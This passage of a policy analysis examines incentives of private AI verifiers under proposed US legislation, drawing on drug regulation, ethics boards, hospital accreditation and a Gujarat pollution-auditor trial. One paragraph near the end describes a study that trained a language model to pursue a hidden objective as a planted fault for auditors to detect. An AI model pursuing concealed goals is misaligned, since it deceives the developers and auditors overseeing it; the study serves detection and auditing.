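The two rules set the same risk limit only if the overseer's losses are in the same proportion as society's. In a hypothetical example, a delay would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits and a disaster would cost it $98 billion, so society should accept a risk of up to 2 percent. The overseer would lose $60 million after a disaster but only $120,000, in complaints and difficult meetings, for holding back a harmless model, so it will refuse any model with a risk above 0.2 percent.

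A model with a 1 percent chance of disaster falls between those limits. Releasing it would cost society $980 million on average and holding it back would cost $1.98 billion, so the overseer's refusal leaves society $1 billion worse off.

Client fees push the other way. The verifier in the earlier example had two clients, each worth $30 million in profit, and strictness made a client 40 percentage points likelier to leave. Refusing a model therefore costs that verifier $12 million on average, whether or not the model is dangerous. Adding this cost, F, changes its rule to:

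p < (C + F) ÷ (C + L)

| Who decides | Cost of refusing a harmless model | Cost of approving a dangerous one | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 billion | $98 billion | 2 percent |
| Overseer with no fee at stake | $120,000 | $60 million | 0.2 percent |
| Verifier that fears losing its client | $12.12 million | $60 million | 20 percent |

The same organisation could be ten times too strict or ten times too lenient, depending on who pays it. Its fear of blame and its fear of losing the client would cancel out only if a refusal made the client about 3.6 percentage points more likely to leave, which no legislature can ensure.

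A verifier can also make both mistakes with the same client. Developers mind a three-month delay much more than a 50-page document. A nervous verifier that needs to keep the client may therefore approve the model and ask for the document, which it can use to defend itself if something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would encourage this, because each extra recommendation would make the verifier's licence a little easier to defend afterwards.

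The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p, which AI experts could easily disagree about by a factor of ten. It counts delay only as a loss, although a verifier can use the time to run more tests. It also does not account for whether anyone can reverse the decision. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded, so society should demand more certainty before a developer publishes a model for download.

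### What happened to new drugs after 1962

The best-known evidence of excessive caution concerns a 1962 American drug law. Until then, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object within a set time. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs worked and ended automatic approval.

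Sam Peltzman evaluated the law in 1973. American companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman's statistical model, built from the years before the law, predicted that the earlier rate would have continued without it. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all the drugs they bought.

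Other economists doubted that the law explained the whole decline, since scientists might have been running out of easy discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed a similar law at the time. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain. They concluded that American regulation had probably at least doubled the cost of developing a drug, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

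The savings may also have been larger than Peltzman thought. The 1962 law made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. These figures don't show how much people had spent on the ineffective products, but they make it harder to argue that the old market had few of them.

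Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) later applied something close to the approval rule above, weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one for many different diseases. Regulators normally accept a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass its trial. They calculated that the best figure was 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. This is a reason to adjust scrutiny to the stakes rather than loosen it everywhere.

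Fees and deadlines can also reduce delay. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has promised to review applications on a schedule. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, although the agency disputed their data. Drug companies can't take an application to a rival agency, so the fees don't give them the power over the FDA that a developer would have over its verifier.

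The main American proposals for AI do not make developers wait for permission, the part of drug regulation that causes the most delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, but it does not have to wait for its verifier's next assessment. Under Ball's scheme, a developer that fails to get a certificate may still release its model without the safe harbour. Peltzman's figures are therefore a poor forecast of these schemes' initial effects, though they remain a warning in case the schemes become more like drug regulation.

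### How requirements pile up

Rules can become a burden even if no overseer blocks a model. After each incident, the overseer adds a requirement meant to prevent a repeat. An official who later proposes removing it gains almost nothing and will look reckless if a similar incident follows. The staff and consultants who help companies comply also have a reason to defend the requirement.

A verifier that adds 12 requirements a year and removes none will have 120 after ten years. Each may have seemed sensible at the time. This can happen without anyone asking whether a developer should have to meet all 120, or whether some stopped making sense after the technology changed.

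American administrative law makes government rules particularly hard to remove. An agency must usually publish a proposed repeal, invite comments and justify its decision, just as it does for a new rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court found that officials had not adequately justified dropping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. These requirements protect the public from an agency that wants to please an industry, but they also help outdated rules survive.

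Requirements tend to shift towards whatever an inspector can check. The accounting scholar Michael Power described this in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book on the spread of auditing in British public life. Auditors cannot easily tell whether a school teaches well, so they check whether it has a system for monitoring its teaching and records of that system at work. The school then reorganises to produce good records. Power interprets a trend and does not measure how common the problem is. AI verifiers would still face the same temptation, because checking that a risk committee met four times and kept minutes is much easier than finding out whether a model could deceive its developer.

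The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly reasonable duties add up. In a year with no new models and no incidents, one of the largest developers and its overseers would normally produce at least 17 documents:

| Document | Number a year |
|---|---|
| Summary of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | 4 |
| Verifier's assessment | 2 |
| Developer's reply to the verifier | 2 |
| Verifier's opinion of the reply | 2 |
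| Developer's report to the government | 2 |
| Public summary and redacted copy of the assessment | 2 |
| Outside auditor's report | 1 |
| Public summary and redacted copy of the audit | 1 |
| Registration with the government | 1 |

Each of the seventeen documents has an obvious purpose, and together they would be a small burden for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but some of the work overlaps. The auditor must check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, and the developer's report to the government must include the verifier's finding on the same question.

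People who want stricter oversight often ask for more records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the bill would begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen. Such records would help investigators, who often struggle to reconstruct a decision months later, but they would also add to developers' daily paperwork, whether or not an investigator ever needed them.

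### Research ethics boards

In the United States, researchers generally need permission from an ethics board, called an institutional review board, to study people. These boards resemble AI verifiers because there are many of them, most are outside the government, and they apply general federal rules to technical work. Most belong to universities or hospitals, but some are independent companies.

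Green and colleagues (2006) tried to run one observational study at 43 clinics for military veterans, and the clinics' boards judged the same proposal differently. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 gave it a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals. The boards could not all have been right, and most of those hours went into work that at least some boards thought unnecessary.

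Caution can also interrupt work that is already saving lives. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, led a project that got intensive care units in Michigan to follow a short checklist when inserting catheters, with steps such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds over 18 months. In 2007 the federal office that oversees ethics boards decided that the project was research on people and had lacked proper review, so the researchers stopped collecting data. In early 2008, after a public outcry, the office allowed the work to continue. The blame problem worked in reverse here, because officials changed course once newspapers drew attention to the harm caused by caution.

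Critics still can't show that the boards do more harm than good. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found plenty of evidence about delay and inconsistency, but none of the studies measured how well the boards protect people. Nobody knows how many dangerous studies the boards have prevented, including those that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

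Instead of waiting for a slow university committee, a drug company can choose a commercial board, pay it and expect a quick answer. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, independent boards conducted 25 percent of reviews of research on new drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

But investigators from the same office had shown in 2009 how badly a commercial board could fail. They invented a company and a risky study in which surgeons would pour a gel into patients' abdomens, and sent the study to three boards. Two refused it, but Coast IRB approved it. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are. The test does show why a developer's ability to switch is an uncertain remedy for undue caution, since the developer could use it to avoid necessary questions as well as needless forms.

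### A hospital inspector with 1,550 requirements

In 1917 the American College of Surgeons wrote a minimum standard for hospitals that had five requirements and fit on one page. The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, took over the work in the early 1950s. By 2025 it had about 1,550 requirements for hospitals.

Hospitals pay the Commission for accreditation, which is voluntary because they can choose another accreditor or a state inspection instead. Since 1965, a hospital with the Commission's approval has generally counted in law as meeting the conditions for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

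Despite its many requirements, the Commission often missed serious deficiencies. In 2004 GAO examined 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had visited soon after the Commission did. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and at 123 of those, or 78 percent, the Commission had found none. It missed 167 of the 241 deficiencies overall. These 241 were only about 2 percent of the federal conditions that state inspectors had checked, so most hospitals met most conditions. The Commission had also just changed its methods, and GAO could not yet judge the new ones.

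Studies of patients suggest that the Commission's work does a little good. Lam and colleagues (2018) compared more than four million older patients at privately accredited hospitals and at hospitals inspected by state agencies. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Death rates after surgery were the same. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were slightly less likely to be readmitted, but patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals that used the Commission did no better than those that used other private accreditors.

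The comparison cannot show what would happen without inspections, because every hospital in it was inspected. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found a clue by comparing patients admitted during the Commission's unannounced visits with patients admitted in the weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03 percent of those admitted during a visit died, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. The requirements were the same in every week, so the lower death rate probably came from staff taking more care when they knew inspectors were present. If so, frequent surprise visits might improve safety more than adding rules would.

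The Commission eventually decided that it was asking for too much. It dropped 168 standards at the start of 2023. In June 2025 it announced that it would remove 714 requirements for hospitals from January 2026, cutting the total from about 1,550 to roughly 800. Hospitals' compliance work may not fall by as much, because some of the old requirements repeated others or overlapped with federal rules that still apply. But the cut shows that a private overseer can reduce its own demands, even if it takes decades.

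### Leaving the scheme or changing verifier

Ball relies partly on voluntary participation to keep demands reasonable. A developer that expects the safe harbour to save it $50 million a year in lawsuits, for example, will leave once certification costs more than that, so a verifier can't impose a larger burden without losing the client. If a legislature weakened the safe harbour, this limit would fall, and Ball accepts that some developers might then decline to join.

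The limit is real, but it restrains expensive safeguards that work as well as useless paperwork, because a developer would leave over either. It may also weaken with time. Hospitals found accreditation hard to avoid once it brought them Medicare payments, and AI developers might find certification just as hard to avoid if insurers or large customers insisted on it. The FRONTIER Act gives the largest developers no option to leave.

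Competition between verifiers would remain, and Ball expects it to limit regulation's tendency to become more complex and expensive. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer would want a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, says that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, whereas a legislature that tried to write perfect rules would leave those rules fixed.

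Ball also hopes that verifiers will specialise, so that a small company adapting someone else's model would not have to follow rules meant for the developer that trained it. This seems the strongest argument for having several verifiers, because applying one set of rules to companies that do different things creates a lot of needless complexity.

The Joint Commission's history is less encouraging. Although it had rivals for decades, including one that Medicare recognised in 2008, it still had about 1,550 requirements in 2025. It had also kept most of the market, with about 85 percent of the privately accredited hospitals in Lam and colleagues' study. Competition may do little to limit requirements when customers think the best-known certificate is the safest. When competition does work, it can also make verifiers lenient, as it seems to have done in vehicle testing.

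Verifiers can't compete over anything the government makes them all do. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license the verifiers, set minimum requirements for every assessment. Those requirements could prevent careless work, but if the list grew too long, an AI company could not avoid it by changing verifiers.

### Limiting the government's power to make rules

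Ball would deny the licensing body any broad power to make rules. Its review of applications would focus on whether a verifier has the technical ability to do the job. Legislators would have to forbid the body to consider anything unrelated to injury or loss of property, unless they also extended the safe harbour to cover such matters.

This would stop the government from adding rules, but the verifiers could still add them, because they would write the detailed standards. It could also leave the government too weak to correct a bad overseer. When GAO reported on the Joint Commission in 2004, the agency that runs Medicare could not restrict or remove the Commission's special status, because Congress had written it into law. Congress did not end that status until 2008. Ball's commission would be stronger because it could revoke a verifier's licence, but it might hesitate to do something so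 drastic to one that was only asking for too much.

The FRONTIER Act gives the government more room to make rules. It limits the Under Secretary's authority to listed subjects, such as the contents of safety frameworks and the licensing of verifiers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes that authority as "narrow". But the list includes any other rule reasonably necessary to run the licensing system, which could cover a great deal. The Under Secretary must also review the rules on safety frameworks every year and update them as needed, but is not instructed to look for rules to remove.

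Nobody would be responsible for noticing excessive caution either. GAO would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry, and the Under Secretary would report on safety incidents. Neither would have to report how long assessments delay useful models or which requirements achieve nothing. The bill would therefore produce regular evidence of harm that verifiers allowed but hardly any of benefits they delayed, the same imbalance that makes overseers too cautious.

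King thinks the bill's ban on new state duties is necessary to avoid repetitive or contradictory rules. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had opposed a broader ban on state laws in the bill's June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, labour and civil society had all opposed that draft. A single weak federal rule would reduce protection as well as paperwork. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals.

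### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's central test requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which resembles the rule that would be best for society. Verifiers must consider how likely and how large the benefits and harms are. An overseer that applied the test honestly could not refuse a model simply because something might go wrong.

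The test compares the wrong totals. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits over its lifetime and has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $98 billion. The benefits outweigh the expected harm of $9.8 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of disaster to 1 percent but delay release by two months, at a cost of $1 billion. The safeguard would prevent about $8.8 billion of expected harm, yet the model passes without it. A better test would compare the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Under that test, the developer would have to add this safeguard, but would have good grounds to refuse one that costs more than it saves.

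Under the bill, the comparison also excludes smaller harms, such as an incident that kills 40 people. The developer will usually know most about the benefits and have a strong reason to exaggerate them. The test as written therefore favours release, but the verifier may advise against it for fear of losing its licence. Developers may be able to ignore that advice, since the bill requires them to respond to recommendations but does not expressly require them to carry them out. However, a developer that refused would risk a public record of its verifier's disapproval.

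### Thresholds that can only rise

A fixed threshold tends to cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Ball warns that a threshold meant for the most advanced models will eventually cover smaller firms that can't afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and by requiring a review at least every two years.

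King supports the bill but thinks this limit is too strong. If researchers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold, and the Under Secretary could do nothing about it. The limit also conflicts with other parts of the bill. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover every developer whose work poses a catastrophic risk, and to take account of more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

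King would let the computing threshold move in either direction, and would prefer to cover any model that scores high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities. King also wants to close a gap in the definition of the largest developers. The definition requires both high revenue and high spending, so a research company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not need a verifier. These changes seem right for catastrophic risk, which depends on what a model can do, not on its developer's revenue. Congress could still guard against the gradual expansion of coverage by requiring the Under Secretary to publish evidence of danger before lowering a threshold.

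Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's figure, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria every year. They might cover more of Anthropic's smaller competitors than the bill would, so proposing them is not obviously a sacrifice for Anthropic.

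### Courts and limited discretion

Anthropic's framework offers legislators several ways to stop an agency from overreaching, which they could combine as they liked:

- The agency could impose penalties or restrictions only by suing the developer, with faster or temporary measures for imminent catastrophes.
- It could act only on listed violations, and not on its own assessment of a model's risk.
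- It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could get a quick review in court.

Under the list of violations, an agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent enough, or given too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act if it believed that everyone had filed the right documents but reached the wrong conclusion. This would restrain a nervous official, but it would make the private evaluator's judgement decisive. An agency would also find it much easier to prove in court that a document was missing than that a model was dangerous.

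The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce immediately suspend a model that appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, using a provisional order that would lapse within 45 days. The developer could ask the Secretary for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But except on constitutional claims, no court could intervene until the Secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need to make a new finding based on current facts for each renewal. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds.

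A developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the case. Fathom says OpenAI opposes any government power to block models, so OpenAI would presumably find that limit too weak. Others think the government would have too little power. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report many incidents that had harmed nobody, yet the government could act only on very large dangers. Officials might see a series of small failures over months without being able to order a fix.

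Letting the government act first seems reasonable when a catastrophe is imminent. Under the approval rule, a 45-day delay that costs $500 million is worth accepting to avoid a $98 billion disaster if the chance of that disaster is more than about 0.5 percent. The time limits matter a great deal because officials who never had to repeat this calculation could use it to justify almost any length of delay.

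Courts are much less useful against the slow growth of rules, because a developer will sue over an order that shuts down its best model but not over one more quarterly report. The prospect of a lawsuit can even add paperwork, since an overseer that expects to defend its decisions in court will want a fuller record of each.

### Making requirements expire

Expiry dates would limit the accumulation of rules more directly. If a verifier adds 12 requirements a year and each lapses after five years unless someone justifies it again, the verifier will never have more than 60 requirements that nobody has reconsidered. An official also takes less blame for letting a rule lapse than for abolishing it.

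Governments have had some success with the cruder method of cutting the number of rules. In 2001 the Canadian province of British Columbia counted its regulatory requirements and set out to cut them by a third. It made ministries remove two requirements for every one they added, and it beat the target within three years. But a trivial form and a vital safety check count the same, so ministries could meet the target by removing whatever was easiest.

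Developers could exploit expiry by lobbying to let an inconvenient rule lapse quietly. The licensing body could reduce this risk by making verifiers publish which requirements they had dropped and why. The FRONTIER Act already makes emergency orders expire, and Congress could do the same for the rules that every verifier must follow.

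## Safeguards on who appoints, pays and rechecks the verifier

Expiry dates can reduce what a verifier demands, but they don't stop it from being too lenient. The best evidence on how to prevent leniency comes from factories in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that changed who chose the factories' pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

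### How Gujarat's old system worked

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to get a yearly outside audit, on top of official inspections. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board regulated about 20,000 plants and, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), had too few staff to inspect them all.

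The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and ordered safeguards that resemble current proposals for AI. Auditors needed technical degrees, and each team needed a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed false reports.

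These safeguards failed. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about $800, but plants paid $480 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Officials thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory look. Industry asked the court to scrap the audits because the board was not acting on them.

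### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the board changed four things:

| Part of the reform | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat $900 per plant from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit |
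| Backchecks | Engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700 |

Late in the trial the colleges also remeasured pollution at plants under the old system, without having told the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a plant would pass and the reading would still look believable. Only 19 percent of the colleges' readings were.

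Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant was within the limit. The reform cut this to about 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. This result is less certain than the one about honesty. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, though it remains statistically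 significant.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. When the board found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases just over the limit. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely to follow. An honest AI verifier would likewise achieve little if a developer could ignore its findings without penalty.

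Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because they could count only some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can take the extra money and keep inventing readings. If someone checks their work but plants still choose them, auditors known for leniency still win business. And if a plant cannot refuse an auditor, the auditor could demand extra money for a good report unless someone else sets its fee.

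The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants and stayed flat at the others, which suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful. After the colleges rechecked one of a firm's plants under the old system, the firm seems to have reported more accurately at its other plants under that system. In the earlier inequality, random assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor loses by being strict, and backchecks raise the chance of catching a lenient one.

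Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. The board approved the changes in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and did not start until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. As of 2019, however, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves, and nobody was going back to the plants to remeasure. 3ie could not get an official explanation and suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have had some influence. The trial does not show how well the other changes work without remeasurement, which was the part most likely to expose a false report.

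Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held consultations on similar schemes but changed nothing. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to audits that the company assigns. If officials read those clauses broadly, companies could keep choosing their own auditors.

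The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might start colluding with the auditors.

### Why AI risk is harder to remeasure

Gujarat's limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors and the colleges measured the particles with the same equipment and procedure, so honest error could not explain the gap between 7 and 59 percent.

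AI risk has no comparable unit. Two honest teams can test the same model and disagree because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A team that cannot get a model to help with a cyberattack has not shown that nobody else could. A licensing body therefore couldn't treat every disagreement between a verifier and a second team as evidence of leniency. Paying verifiers for accuracy could also lead them to copy the second team's usual methods to match its results, and both would then miss the same dangers.

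Parts of a verifier's work are easy to recheck. A second team could find out whether the verifier ran the tests it reported, whether a saved copy of the model produces similar scores, and whether the report left out bad results in the verifier's files. But the second team can only offer another opinion on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, because that is a matter of judgement. One disagreement would prove little, though if a verifier's opinions were more lenient than the second team's year after year, the licensing body would have good reason to investigate.

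The licensing body could also plant a fault and see whether the verifier finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on a similar idea, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried something like this with AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. Such a test avoids arguments about the right answer, because whoever planted the fault knows what it is. However, a developer would have to help prepare the model and keep the secret from its own verifier.

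Rechecking is affordable because there are few developers. In the earlier example, five developers each paid a verifier $20 million a year. If each received two reports a year, the ten reports would cost $10 million each. Rechecking a random fifth of them, or two reports, would cost about $20 million if each backcheck cost as much as the original report. Rechecking all ten would cost $100 million, or at most 0.4 percent of the combined revenue of five developers that each earned at least $5 billion. If each report had a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, a verifier that softened every report on a single client would have a 74 percent chance of facing at least one backcheck of those reports within three years.

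### The American plan to assign credit raters

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States nearly took away banks' power to choose which agency first rated their structured finance products, including the collateralized debt obligations that agencies had overrated. In May 2010 the Senate approved Senator Al Franken's proposal for a new board, with an investor majority, to choose the agency instead. The bank selling the product would still have paid for the rating and could have bought more ratings. The board could have assigned agencies by lottery, and it could have given more work to those whose ratings proved accurate.

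Section 939F of the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to adopt the Senate's version unless it decided that another system would serve the public and investors better.

The financial industry objected. One association told the SEC that the system would be "costly, imperfect, and untested" and that every way of paying for ratings creates some conflict of interest. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepted that assignment would stop issuers from shopping for ratings, but pointed out that the assigning body would have conflicts too, since its junior analysts might hope for better-paid jobs in the investment business. The same risk applies to AI, because whoever assigned verifiers could do a developer a favour by choosing a lenient one, unless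 the choice was random and outsiders could confirm that it was.

In December 2012, the SEC's staff reported on three options, which the law firm Orrick summarised: create the assignment system, improve an existing programme that gave rival agencies the data to publish ratings nobody had ordered, or try other ways of paying for ratings. The staff did not choose between them and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC tightened other rules for rating agencies in 2014 but never set up the assignment system, although the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* still requires it to.

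The SEC never had to reject the plan, because Congress had given it wide discretion and no firm deadline for the new rule. Further study was always easier than fighting the industry. The complaint that assignment was untested is weaker now than it was in 2012, because the Gujarat results came out in 2013. A legislature that wants someone other than developers to assign AI verifiers would be wise to require it in the statute.

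### Paying verifiers from a common fund

A common fund would collect money from all developers and pay verifiers at rates that no single developer controls. Anthropic suggests either such a fund or direct government funding. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Congress has done something similar in accounting, where public companies pay a compulsory fee, based on their market value, that supports the PCAOB. A company cannot reduce its share because it disliked an inspection. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend that fee to cover verification and divide it by revenue. A developer with 40 percent of these developers' combined revenue would then pay $40 million of a $100 million bill, whichever verifier it got.

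A compulsory fund would remove a developer's power to punish its own verifier, but developers could still lobby together for a smaller fund. A voluntary fund would be a much weaker safeguard, because a large contributor could threaten to leave. The Gujarat trial offers no evidence on this point, since its researchers raised the money and the plants under the reform paid nothing into the pool.

Someone would also have to set the fee. The researchers in Gujarat based theirs on the board's standard charges for taking and analysing samples, but assessing a new AI model has no standard price. If the fee were too low, verifiers would cut corners, as Gujarat's auditors had. Even a generous flat fee gives verifiers a reason to do as little work as possible, so a common fund also needs backchecks.

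### Rating verifiers and assigning them at random

To counter verifier shopping, Anthropic also suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria announced in advance, such as how rigorous their public reasoning is, and then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases". This would fix a weakness of a simple lottery, which gives a careless verifier as much work as a careful one.

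The rating would only be as good as its criteria. Rigorous public reasoning is a sensible criterion, but a verifier can argue well from evidence that a developer selected, and redactions may hide the most important evidence. Backchecks and planted faults would give the agency better information. Anthropic presents the scheme as an option for agencies and does not list it among the duties it wants the law to impose on developers. A developer that supported random assignment only as an option would give up nothing until a legislature acted.

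Random assignment works best when there are many verifiers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to join the reformed system than were needed. In a market with three AI verifiers, one might have close ties to the developer and another might have no free staff, which would leave only one to assign.

Choosing a new verifier by lottery every year would also waste much of the verifier's work, since it might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must spend a lot of time learning about a client. With a single three-year term and no renewal, a verifier would have time to learn the developer's systems and would not need to please the developer to keep the job. The verifier's staff could still hope for jobs at the developer, so they would need separate rules.

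### Rules for verifiers' staff

Ball would make verifiers' staff sell their shares in developers, and suggests limiting how many staff may come from the AI industry. Requiring staff to sell their shares is worthwhile because it removes a clear reason to hide bad news. The rule may be slow to apply, since shares in private companies can be difficult to sell, and a forced sale can bring a large tax bill. Federal officials who must sell shares for ethical reasons can often defer the tax if they reinvest in approved assets. Congress could let verifiers' staff do the same.

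A limit on how many people a verifier may hire from industry is harder to defend. Suppose a verifier with 40 staff may hire no more than ten former employees of developers. The limit achieves almost nothing if those ten run the assessments and sign the reports, and it may needlessly keep out useful people if the ten do technical work under someone else's direction. Restricting who leads an assessment of a particular developer would make more sense.

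Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If those terms fixed the auditor's access, time and right to publish, a developer could no longer look for an auditor that would accept less. But the developer could still choose an auditor whose judgements were usually lenient.

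Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. American accounting already has a narrow version of this rule. If a member of an audit team becomes a client's chief executive or takes one of its top finance jobs, the accounting firm generally cannot audit that client until a year has passed. The firm loses the client's business, so it has a reason to watch where its staff go. A similar rule for AI would need to cover technical and policy jobs, since an assessor is more likely to join a developer's safety team than its finance department.

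The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators report on themselves using a standard checklist, which makes their disclosures easier to compare. But the checklist's question about employment did not cover the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. The Forum could fix that by asking about job talks and offers over the past year, though deterring someone willing to lie on a voluntary checklist would be harder.

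### Two sets of rules in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets specific rules on ownership and fees for the yearly auditor, but for the licensed verifier it mostly directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write such rules.

| | Yearly auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other | Left to regulation |
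| Fees | The developer may pay, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results | Left to regulation |
| Disclosure | The report must list the staff and any conflicts of interest | Regulations must cover sources of funding and revenue, and the verifier's checks on its own staff and leaders |
| Approval | None required from the government | The Under Secretary must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry |
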